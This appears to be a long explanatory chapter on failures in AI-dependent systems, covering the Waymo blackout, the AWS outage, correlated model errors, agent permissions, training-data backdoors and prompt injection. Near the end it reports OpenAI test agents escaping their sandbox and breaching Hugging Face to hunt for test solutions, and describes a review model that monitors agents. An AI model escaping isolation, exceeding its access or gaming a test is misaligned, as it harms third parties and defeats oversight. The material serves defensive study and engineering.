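Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were dark by noon and that its cars coped for several hours without notable problems. At about 5 pm requests began to rise well above the usual number, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. From noon to 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these stops happened at dark signals,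 and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars. They seem to have mistaken stops for cars, since the filing implies almost two stops per car.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others hindered firefighters at two fires. Reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended its service. The agency acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut.

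Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software and the staffing are hard to separate, because the software determined when the cars requested help. The arrangement worked as long as the requests came at different times for different reasons, but the power cut caused hundreds of cars to send the same request at once.

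A simple formula shows how quickly this can overwhelm a team:

staff busy at once = requests per minute × minutes per request

Suppose 800 cars each send a request for help once every two hours, and each request takes an employee half a minute to answer. On average, three or four employees are busy at any moment. If a power cut makes each car send a request every five minutes, that number rises to 80. These figures are invented, but they help put actual staffing in perspective. KQED reports that there were 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026.

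Since the power cut, the company has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is probably more effective than hiring enough people to handle the worst day, but it means relying more on the cars' own decisions at the intersections where they used to request human confirmation.

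### A queue that grows by 9,000 orders a day

The shop's review team faces similar arithmetic after the change from euros to cents, with 12,000 flags a day against a capacity of 3,000. Until now the example has assumed that unreviewed orders ship anyway. If the shop holds them for review, 9,000 more are waiting at the end of each day:

| End of day | Orders waiting | Wait for the last order in the queue |
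|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 3 days |
| 2 | 18,000 | 6 days |
| 3 | 27,000 | 9 days |
| 5 | 45,000 | 15 days |

The queue remains after the fault is fixed. If engineers correct the field after five days and flags return to 2,000 a day, the team has time for 1,000 old orders a day and needs another 45 days to catch up. Scoring the waiting orders again with the correct amounts would shorten this. If one in six still deserves a flag, 7,500 remain, and the team can clear them in about eight days.

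Instead of holding flagged orders, the shop can release whatever the team hasn't reviewed by evening, review a sample and release the rest, or switch to the simple rule that flags large orders from new accounts. To compare the four options, assume that the 12,000 flags still include the usual 700 frauds and that another 300 go unflagged. A review still costs €2, a missed fraud €100 and an honest customer who leaves €30.

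| Option | Frauds missed a day | Daily cost to the shop | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 300 | €54,000, plus €30 for each customer who gives up | Thousands of honest customers, who wait for days |
| Release | 825 | €88,500 | People whose cards the fraudsters used |
| Sample | 650 | €71,000 | The same people, and honest customers in the sample |
| Simple rule | 450 | €49,000 | Honest customers who are new and order a lot |

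The cost of holding includes eventually reviewing every order. The figure for release is based on the team checking a random quarter of the flags. The figure for the sample is based on the team being able to pick a quarter that contains half of the flagged fraud, perhaps by looking at new accounts first. The team can't use the scores to choose, since the scores caused the problem.

Holding costs less than releasing if fewer than 1,150 honest customers give up each day, about 14% of those waiting. That might be realistic on the first day but is unlikely once the wait reaches two weeks. Waymo's cars were also holding, in effect, and other road users bore much of the burden.

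The simple rule is the cheapest option here, but it relies on the size of the order. If it reads the changed field, it will treat almost every order as large, so the shop has to give it the amount from another source, such as the payment provider's records.

Reviewing a small random sample of flagged orders can also help identify what has gone wrong. Normally about 35 of every 100 flagged orders are fraudulent, but during the incident only about six are. Fifty reviewers could check 100 orders in about 15 minutes, as long as their screens show the correct amounts, and the result would be strong evidence that the model was at fault.

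If nobody chooses an option, the reviewers will probably hurry. A rushed look at every order catches more fraud than a careful check of a random quarter if the reviewers still spot more than 25% of the fraud. But hurried reviewers are also likely to refuse more honest customers, and the managers may not realise that the quality of the checks has changed.

### Testing the reviewers and the model together

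Jatho and Kroll argue that people and machines need testing as one system. The shop can check for most of what can go wrong by asking whether reviewers have enough time, have the authority to stop the model, can work without it, and can handle the busiest day.

**Time to decide.** The shop can measure the time from when an order appears to when a reviewer decides, and compare it with how soon the harm occurs. The payment system refuses orders within seconds, so no reviewer can prevent a wrong refusal. Bainbridge concluded that failures this fast need an automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

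The time is useful only if reviewers notice errors. The shop can mix in a few past orders that the model got wrong and count how many of those mistakes reviewers approve. A few are enough. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. If a reviewer agrees with every score for a month, the shop should check whether the reviewer is right.

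**Authority to stop.** Someone on every shift, including nights and weekends, should be able to switch to the simple rule without asking permission. They also need to know exactly what the switch does, which the Patriot crew did not. By the figures above, switching needlessly costs the shop about €625 an hour, because the rule is worse than a working model. Leaving a faulty model on and releasing unreviewed orders costs about €1,650 an hour more than the rule. Switching is therefore worthwhile once the chance of a real fault exceeds about 28%. An employee who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will wait much longer.

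**Practice without the model.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. The shop's reviewers could judge some orders each week before seeing the score. Their pooled results would show whether the team was losing skill, and the practice would better prepare them for an outage. The shop should also rehearse outages. Practice may not seem worth the effort when the model rarely fails, but that is when people need it most. Bainbridge called it perhaps "the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

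**Peak load.** Operators should compare a team's capacity with the load on the worst plausible day, particularly when an event makes many cases arrive together, and repeat the comparison as the system grows. SFMTA has asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's driverless fleet. If the shop's orders double to 200,000 a day and the model still flags 2% of them, the team will receive 4,000 flags on an ordinary day, 1,000 more than it can check, even with no fault in the system.

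## Choosing an architecture that limits the spread of failures

A team that can check 3,000 orders a day won't keep up with every fault, so the systems around it have to stop most failures before they reach the team. Whether they can depends largely on the architecture, meaning which components it has, what they share, and what each one does when another stops working. Five common design choices let failures spread. Each saves money or effort when nothing is failing, and fixing it means giving up some of that saving.

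| Choice | How failure spreads | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider for everything | All the products that use it stop together | A fallback that doesn't need the provider | Building and maintaining it, and poorer results while it runs |
| Alternatives that share a component | The main system and its backup fail together | Separation: different data, servers and networks | Duplicate equipment, some of it idle |
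| Tight coupling | Systems wait for a component that isn't answering, and stop working too | Time limits and circuit breakers | Some slow but correct answers go to waste |
| Automatic retries | Extra requests keep an overloaded service from recovering | Limits on retries and on queues | Some requests fail that another attempt would have saved |
| Broad permissions | One wrong action damages systems unrelated to the task | Narrow permissions, and a second person's approval for risky changes | Slower work |

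A circuit breaker is a software switch that stops calls to a failing service for a while.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out servers, databases and other cloud services that many AI products run on. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an error in one database's address records disrupted AWS's Northern Virginia region for about fourteen and a half hours. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of a Financial Times article, lists ChatGPT among the services that went offline.

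AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the disruption happened. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns a service's name into the addresses of its machines. A program called the Planner regularly produced new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, installed these lists in DNS. The copies ran independently in separate parts of the region so that the loss of one would do no harm.

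That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a second Enactor had installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its older one. The second Enactor then deleted plans that were many generations old, including the one the slow Enactor had put in force. This emptied DynamoDB's main entry and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

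The three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of a machine, but not against this fault, because all three changed the same records by the same rules. Running more than one Enactor also made the fault possible, since it arose from two of them working at the same time.

Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer because other systems had failed in the meantime. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, manages each physical machine under a lease that it has to keep renewing. The renewals needed the DynamoDB database, so leases ran out during the night. When the database came back, EC2 had so many leases to restore that attempts timed out before finishing and went back in the queue. AWS, which calls this state "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually restricted new work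 and restarted the management machines, which emptied the queues.

New servers could then start, but many had no working network connection because the program that delivers network settings also had a backlog. Load balancers, which share out traffic among servers, ran health checks on these servers before their settings arrived. Healthy servers failed the checks, so the load balancers took them out of service, then put them back when the next check passed. This overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. The connection errors stopped only when engineers turned off the automatic failover.

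Using a different region didn't always help. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region were unable to use one common type of login to run queries on Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia. A customer who used that login for both a main system in Ireland and a backup in Singapore could have been unable to query either.

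EC2 servers that were already running kept working, although new ones couldn't start. The shop can aim for the same result by keeping the current fraud model and its settings on the machines that score orders. If the training pipeline failed, the model would stop getting updates, but those machines would still score orders.

### Limits on waiting and retrying

Tight coupling often arises because one system has to wait for another. Each waiting request holds a resource, such as a connection. As with Waymo's staff, the number in use is the rate of requests times how long each one takes. The shop's 100,000 orders a day come to about 1.2 a second. If the fraud model answers in a tenth of a second, the payment system rarely needs more than one connection. If the model stops answering and the payment system waits 30 seconds for each score, about 35 requests are waiting at any moment. A payment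 system with 20 connections can then take no more orders, although nothing is wrong with it. If it waits only two seconds before using the fixed rule, just two or three requests are waiting at any moment. The time limit should be a little longer than the model needs on a busy day, or the payment system will discard valid scores.

If the model has been down for an hour, waiting even two seconds for it is pointless. A circuit breaker could open when, say, half of the last 20 calls have failed. Orders then go straight to the fixed rule, and the model can recover without a stream of new requests. After 30 seconds, the breaker lets one test call through and closes again if the call succeeds.

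A circuit breaker responds only to the kinds of failure its designers set it to count. During the AWS outage, the company's Support Center moved to another region as planned. It could also bypass the system that held account information if that system failed to respond successfully. But the system returned invalid answers, which didn't trigger the bypass, so the Support Center locked out legitimate customers. Likewise, if the shop's breaker counted only missing scores, it would have stayed closed when the amounts changed from euros to cents. The alarm on hourly flags would cover that case, but it should probably alert a person instead of opening the breaker, because real fraud can also set it off.

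Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. If the phone app, the order service and the payment system each try up to four times, one customer's order can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the fraud model. Three rules limit this:

- Only one layer retries.
- It waits longer after each failure, with some randomness so that callers don't all come back at once.
- Retries may make up at most a tenth of normal traffic, which keeps the total load at or below 110%.

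Long queues do similar damage. Suppose a service handles 100 requests a minute and callers give up after five minutes. Once 2,000 requests are waiting, a new one waits 20 minutes, by which time its caller has given up and perhaps sent another. The service then spends all its time on requests whose callers have given up. If the queue holds at most 400 requests and the service refuses the rest immediately, nobody waits longer than four minutes, so every answer arrives in time to be useful. AWS said it would adopt a version of this for EC2, limiting new work according to the length of the queue.

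Automatic protection also needs limits. AWS is limiting how much capacity each of its load balancers can remove when health checks fail. Similarly, the shop could prevent its software from taking more than a third of the scoring machines out of service, even if they all fail their health checks. If more than a third were broken, some would stay in use, but a faulty check could never remove every machine.

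### Depending on one provider

On 2 June 2026, several of Anthropic's services had raised error rates for nearly six hours, from 06:04 to 11:49 UTC, which covers most of a working morning in Europe. These times come from Pingoru's *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026), a monitoring company's copy of Anthropic's status updates. Anthropic said at 06:39 that it had identified the problem, but it didn't report a fix until 10:42. The entry doesn't give a cause for the errors.

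The incident affected the Claude website, the developers' console, the coding tool Claude Code, and the API, which other companies' programs use to access the models. A company whose product ran on the API might have planned to write a workaround in an emergency, but if its engineers relied on Claude Code, they may have had trouble writing it.

The shop might rent a language model to read customers' refund requests. The cheapest fallback during an outage is probably a web form with a list of products and reasons, which an ordinary program can process. Customers would find the form less convenient, but that may be acceptable for a few hours a year. A second language model would serve them better, but it costs more to maintain because prompts and output formats need testing on both models.

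### Why a second model may add little

If a model is unavailable 1% of the time, a backup that is equally reliable seems to reduce the risk to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. This is correct only if the two fail independently. Let p be the probability that one model is unavailable, and let b be the share of its failures that come from a common cause, which takes down both. The probability that neither is available is then approximately

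bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first part covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 1% and b = 0.3, this gives

0.3 × 0.01 + (0.7 × 0.01)² = 0.003049

or about 0.305%, thirty times the figure for independent models. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the results for different values of b are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Hours with no model: two models | Hours with no model: three models |
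|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 87.6 |

A single model would be unavailable for 87.6 hours. With b = 0.3, a second model prevents about 61 of those hours, which may well be worth the cost. A third prevents less than half an hour more, because it does nothing about the common causes. With two models, reducing b from 0.3 to 0.1 would prevent another 17 hours, so owners of a two-model system should usually spend any further money on separating the models rather than adding a third.

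Few companies know their b. They can estimate it roughly by counting how often the backup was also down in past incidents. If it was down in three of ten failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The dependency map provides further evidence because it marks shared components, typically the cloud region, the login service, the program that prepares the inputs, and the switch meant to change from one model to the other. An attacker who compromised any of these could also take down both models at once.

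A simple fallback often has a lower b than a second model. The web form doesn't need a graphics processor, a prompt or a contract with an AI company. It may produce worse results than a language model on almost every request and still protect the shop better during an outage.

### The chatbot outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026, so companies that used one of them as a backup for another could not rely on it. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

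According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), the providers gave different explanations. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic said an infrastructure issue had affected Claude. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 7:43 am Pacific time. It fixed the error about 34 minutes later, but its status page recorded another period of errors afterwards.

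The length of the overlap depends on how one counts OpenAI's errors. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) puts it at 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Anthropic's incident, so it seems to count OpenAI's service as disrupted the whole time. Counting only the routing error gives 34 minutes.

When these reports appeared, no provider had linked the incidents, and Xinhua reported the next day that public information didn't confirm a connection. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were relying on the Memphis centre, but neither report names them.

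The timing alone is some evidence that the outages were connected. If three services were each down 1% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But outages are more likely at some times of day than others, because engineers release changes during working hours and demand tends to peak at the same times for all providers. People who lose one chatbot may also try another and overload it, so one outage could cause another even if the services share no components. No provider reported that this happened on 3 September, but the possibility is a reason to ask a backup provider how much extra traffic it guarantees to accept.

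### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can both be available and still make the same errors. When many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if nothing breaks. In their setting, firms compete to hire from the same applicants. A shared algorithm may rank applicants more accurately than any firm could alone, yet the firms can make worse choices overall when they all use it. If it overrates an applicant, every firm does too. A firm that ranks applicants separately makes more mistakes, but it may spot a good applicant whom the others have missed.

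In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) were concerned that the same person may be rejected everywhere. They proposed that models built from shared components are more likely to produce matching outcomes. For example, two companies could buy from different vendors and still reject the same applicant because both products use the same underlying model.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how far language models share their errors. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions that both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard,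 the figures were 42% and 13%.

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger set of models and 2 on Helm. Using different providers therefore reduces agreement a little, but most of it remains. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which limits how well two excellent models can check each other. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

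These percentages describe how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas b concerns how often they fail together. The percentages help to estimate how well comparing the models' answers would catch errors. Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 100 questions. If they agree on 60 of those, a program that looks for disagreements will miss those 60 errors. If the questions are yes-or-no, such as whether an order is fraudulent, it will miss all 100, because each question has only one wrong answer.

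Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A team that uses a model as a judge should therefore first compare its marks with answers that people have checked.

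The researchers also simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake.

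Other results from the same simulation are reasons not to pursue diversity for its own sake. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if all firms used the same model. Firms did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed the drawback of their similarity. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss of overall welfare from monoculture in one type of hiring market, and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave. It leaves open whether this applies to other mathematical models of monoculture.

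Shared errors harm the builder of a single system more directly, because a backup or a checker is useful only when it is right and the main model is wrong. A weaker method that works differently can be a better check than a stronger one that works the same way. To check refunds, the shop could compare the amount a language model approves with the price in the order database. The database doesn't contain the refund policy, but its prices stay the same even if the model misreads a customer's message.

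### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

Many newer systems divide a task among several agents, which creates more routes for errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of agents on six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and computer administration. It tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

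In the independent arrangement, agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised one, a coordinating agent hands out the work and checks the results. In the decentralised one, agents debate, and the hybrid has both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. All the arrangements had the same average text budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller share.

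| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Extra reasoning turns | 0 | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Error amplification in the traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Failure rate relative to a single agent | 1.0 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, taken from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computing the independent agents' coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed 53% of the tasks. The last row, calculated here from the completion rates, compares actual failures. Kim and colleagues estimate that failures increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

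Theory also gives a much lower limit than 17. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that err independently and whose joint result fails if any error survives. Such a team fails at most n times as often as one agent, so a team of three fails at most three times as often.

The averages obscure large differences between types of task. In financial analysis, centralised teams completed 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%. One agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. In Minecraft planning, single agents completed 56.8%, centralised teams 28.2% and independent teams 17.0%. Each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work mostly produced messages about things that one agent could have looked up immediately.

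Adding agents tended to help only where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time, which was the best-supported pattern in the study. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models succeed alone on more tasks, so the case for using several agents is probably weaker now, though it could still be strong for work that divides naturally into separate parts.

The evidence that a coordinator stops errors is mixed. Centralised teams left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases, while single agents did so in 15.8% to 25.2%. The improvement was smaller for numerical mistakes, including wrong unit conversions, which occurred in 18.3% of cases for centralised teams and 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents. But once the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements, their measure of error amplification no longer predicted success on its own.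 A coordinator is also a single point of failure, because every agent receives instructions from it and every result passes through it.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) followed individual errors by planting one in the instructions of the first agent and counting how many others adopted it. In a chain, the error moved from one agent to the next in steps. Where agents had several neighbours, repeated exposure made adoption more likely. If each message carrying the error had a 20% chance of being believed, for example, an agent that received it from three others would adopt it with probability

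1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

The paper uses a threshold of 1, like the R in the branching formula, to mark where an error starts to spread quickly. Agreement among the agents is poor evidence that they are right, since they may all have got the same claim from one of them. A coordinator should check important facts against the original data. Letting fewer agents write to a shared record also reduces the ways an error can return as apparent confirmation.

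### What an agent is allowed to change

An agent's permissions determine how much damage a single mistake can do. In December 2025 an interruption at AWS led to a public argument about whether an AI coding tool had caused it. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. An employee quoted by The Stack said there had been two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

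Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had taken place in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

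Despite the dispute, both accounts point to the engineers' permissions. In the reposted Financial Times article, employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to Gizmodo, Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

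Amazon argues that the same mistake could happen with any tool or by hand. That's true, but the agent may still have played a part, because an agent with broad permissions can choose an action that the engineer didn't intend. Public information doesn't show whether the engineer or the agent chose the action here. The remedy is the same in either case, and Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

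An agent that repairs the shop's data pipelines should have its own account, with no more access than the current job needs. For example, the agent could read the order table and change a test copy, but not edit the live table or the payment settings. Permissions that expire after an hour would prevent it from accumulating access over many jobs. Engineers will sometimes have to stop and grant another permission, which is annoying when something urgent has broken.

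Approval also takes time. If the agent makes 30 changes a day and each waits 20 minutes for a colleague, the waiting adds up to ten hours. The colleague may start approving everything without looking. The shop could let the agent make changes that affect no more than a set number of records and that software can undo automatically, and require approval only for deletions, changes to live payments and anything that affects several systems at once. If that leaves three changes a day, the waiting falls to one hour, and the colleague has time to read them.

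## Reducing exposure to attack

Narrow permissions limit both what an agent can break by mistake and what an attacker can do after taking control of it. Most of the calculations so far have treated failures as random in place and time, but an attacker looks for the weakest component and can wait for the worst moment.

Average failure rates understate the risk from attackers, who can look for the cases a model gets wrong and repeat them. Suppose a shop's fraud model catches 70% of ordinary fraud. If a gang finds a kind of order that the model always scores as safe, it will send only that kind, and the model will catch none of them. Two hundred such orders a day would cost the shop €20,000 a day, while its figures for other fraud would stay the same.

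Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter blocks 99% of malicious inputs, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

This assumes that the attempts are independent. Someone who learns from each refusal will probably do better.

A backup model that is down 1% of the time will rarely be down when the main model fails by chance. But an attacker who can stop the main model at will only has to wait until the backup is down for maintenance.

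AI has made looking for weak points much cheaper. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that researchers at the company Calif used AI to find a serious flaw in Java, a programming language common in banking and telecommunications. The company says that finding the flaw took one hour, developing a working attack took two more, and the AI cost less than $200.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Tests before release won't activate the backdoor unless the test data contains the trigger, so a poisoned model can pass with a normal score. Every system that uses the model's output is then exposed, and any model that another team builds from it may be too.

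Earlier research on language models assumed that attackers would control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

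Roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every training-set size, even though the largest set was 43 times the size of the smallest. The percentage of poisoned documents therefore did not determine whether the attack worked. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so the result doesn't show how easily an outsider could do so. The experiment also tested backdoors, not general damage to a model's judgement. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger.

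A company shouldn't count on large amounts of clean data to dilute poisoned examples. With 100 million training documents, a rule that ignores any source supplying less than 0.1% of them could let through nearly 100,000 unchecked documents from a single source. It is safer to record where every example came from and check each new source, however small. The team should also keep the last model it trained before any doubtful data arrived, so that dependent systems can revert to it.

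The shop's labels are its most exposed data. If a gang's small frauds go unreported, they enter the training data as honest orders, and the next model learns to treat similar orders as safe. The shop can limit this by investigating a random sample of orders labeled honest, because the gang can't choose which ones will be checked.

### Downloaded models and software

A package or model from outside may run code inside a company's systems, so one malicious download can affect every team that uses it. If a shop's fraud and credit-limit models load the same library, an attacker who controls the library controls both models, and the payment system will act on whatever scores it receives.

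A familiar name is weak evidence of where something came from. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a project that used OpenAI's name on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The project was trending on the site before anyone found the malware.

A company can reduce this risk by keeping approved copies of files on its own servers and recording each file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. Programs check the fingerprint every time they load the file. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone approved it, so before approving a file, engineers should open it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

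### Hidden instructions and the tools an agent may use

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Suppose a customer's refund request contains a sentence telling the model to approve the full amount. If the model can issue refunds by itself, the payment system will probably pay, because the order comes from a trusted program in the correct format.

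The risk of attack is another reason to have the model identify only the product and why the customer is returning it, and to leave the refund decision to an ordinary program. A hidden instruction could still make the model report a false reason, but it couldn't change the refund amount or the account that receives the money. Customers with unusual problems would have to wait for a person.

Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send email can be tricked into sending the records to a stranger. The shop should therefore review each agent's tools as a set. Where possible, it should split the work so that an agent that reads outside text has no access to private records.

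### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face's systems after inferring that the company might hold the solutions to the test.

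Many other companies download models and data from Hugging Face, so a tampered file there could have reached systems whose owners had never heard of the test. The published reports describe a much narrower effect:

| | What the agents reached | What they did not reach or visibly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Users' content | Five datasets, apparently related to the tests | Other public models, datasets and hosted applications |
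| Databases | One used by the service that processes datasets | The main production database |
| Source code | Four private repositories, which they downloaded | Released code: Hugging Face never accepted the change they proposed |
| Software that others install | No known access to released versions | Published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) |
| Other companies | One user's account at a storage provider, and one customer's application at the cloud company Modal | The two providers' own platforms |

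Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its packages and container images were clean and that it had found no tampering with public models or datasets. A later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the number of datasets and reports that the agents also read operational records tied to search queries.

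OpenAI at first said that its models had breached the production database, but SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* notes that Hugging Face's reconstruction corrected this. The models tried to connect to the database and failed because it accepted connections only from approved addresses.

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a company can find no unauthorised package and still have given an intruder the power to change files. That was partly true here, because OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository. The small downstream effect is only partly evidence of good defences, because the agents were looking for test answers, and an attacker who wanted to reach Hugging Face's users would probably have used the same access differently. The main known burden on ordinary users was replacing access tokens, which Hugging Face recommended as a precaution.

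Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach. OpenAI's own report gives the dates. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to the tests but saw no need to stop them. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the package service unavailable. The next day, engineers found that agents had taken control of the service. The engineers made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. By 9 July, an agent had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

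Supposedly isolated environments shared that service, and many had used the same password for it. Repairing one flaw left the shared route in place. OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several independent controls, since an attacker may get around any single one.

OpenAI also ran records of the incident through its "auto-review" system, in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong, and the reviewer might do worse against an unfamiliar attack. Withholding a permission from the agent prevents its misuse even if the reviewer is deceived.

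### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software to about 430 million people, had a major outage on 12 and 13 November. It lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some British hospitals cancelled operations, and the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated total losses of about $7 billion. The tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to Microsoft 365 also returned errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

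Other failures that week affected JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which stopped departures across the country. Many people suspected that the failures all happened because AI was finding software flaws so quickly that companies were installing fixes without enough testing.

The causes that the organisations gave don't establish this:

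| Organisation | Cause it gave | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An old defect, extra traffic and failed barriers between groups of servers | The defect arrived in a fix, but the fix had been running for months |
| FAA | A faulty router during a network upgrade | Points away from software patches |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Compatible with the claim, but not evidence for it |
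| Apple | An internal update | Would support the claim only if the update was a hurried security fix |

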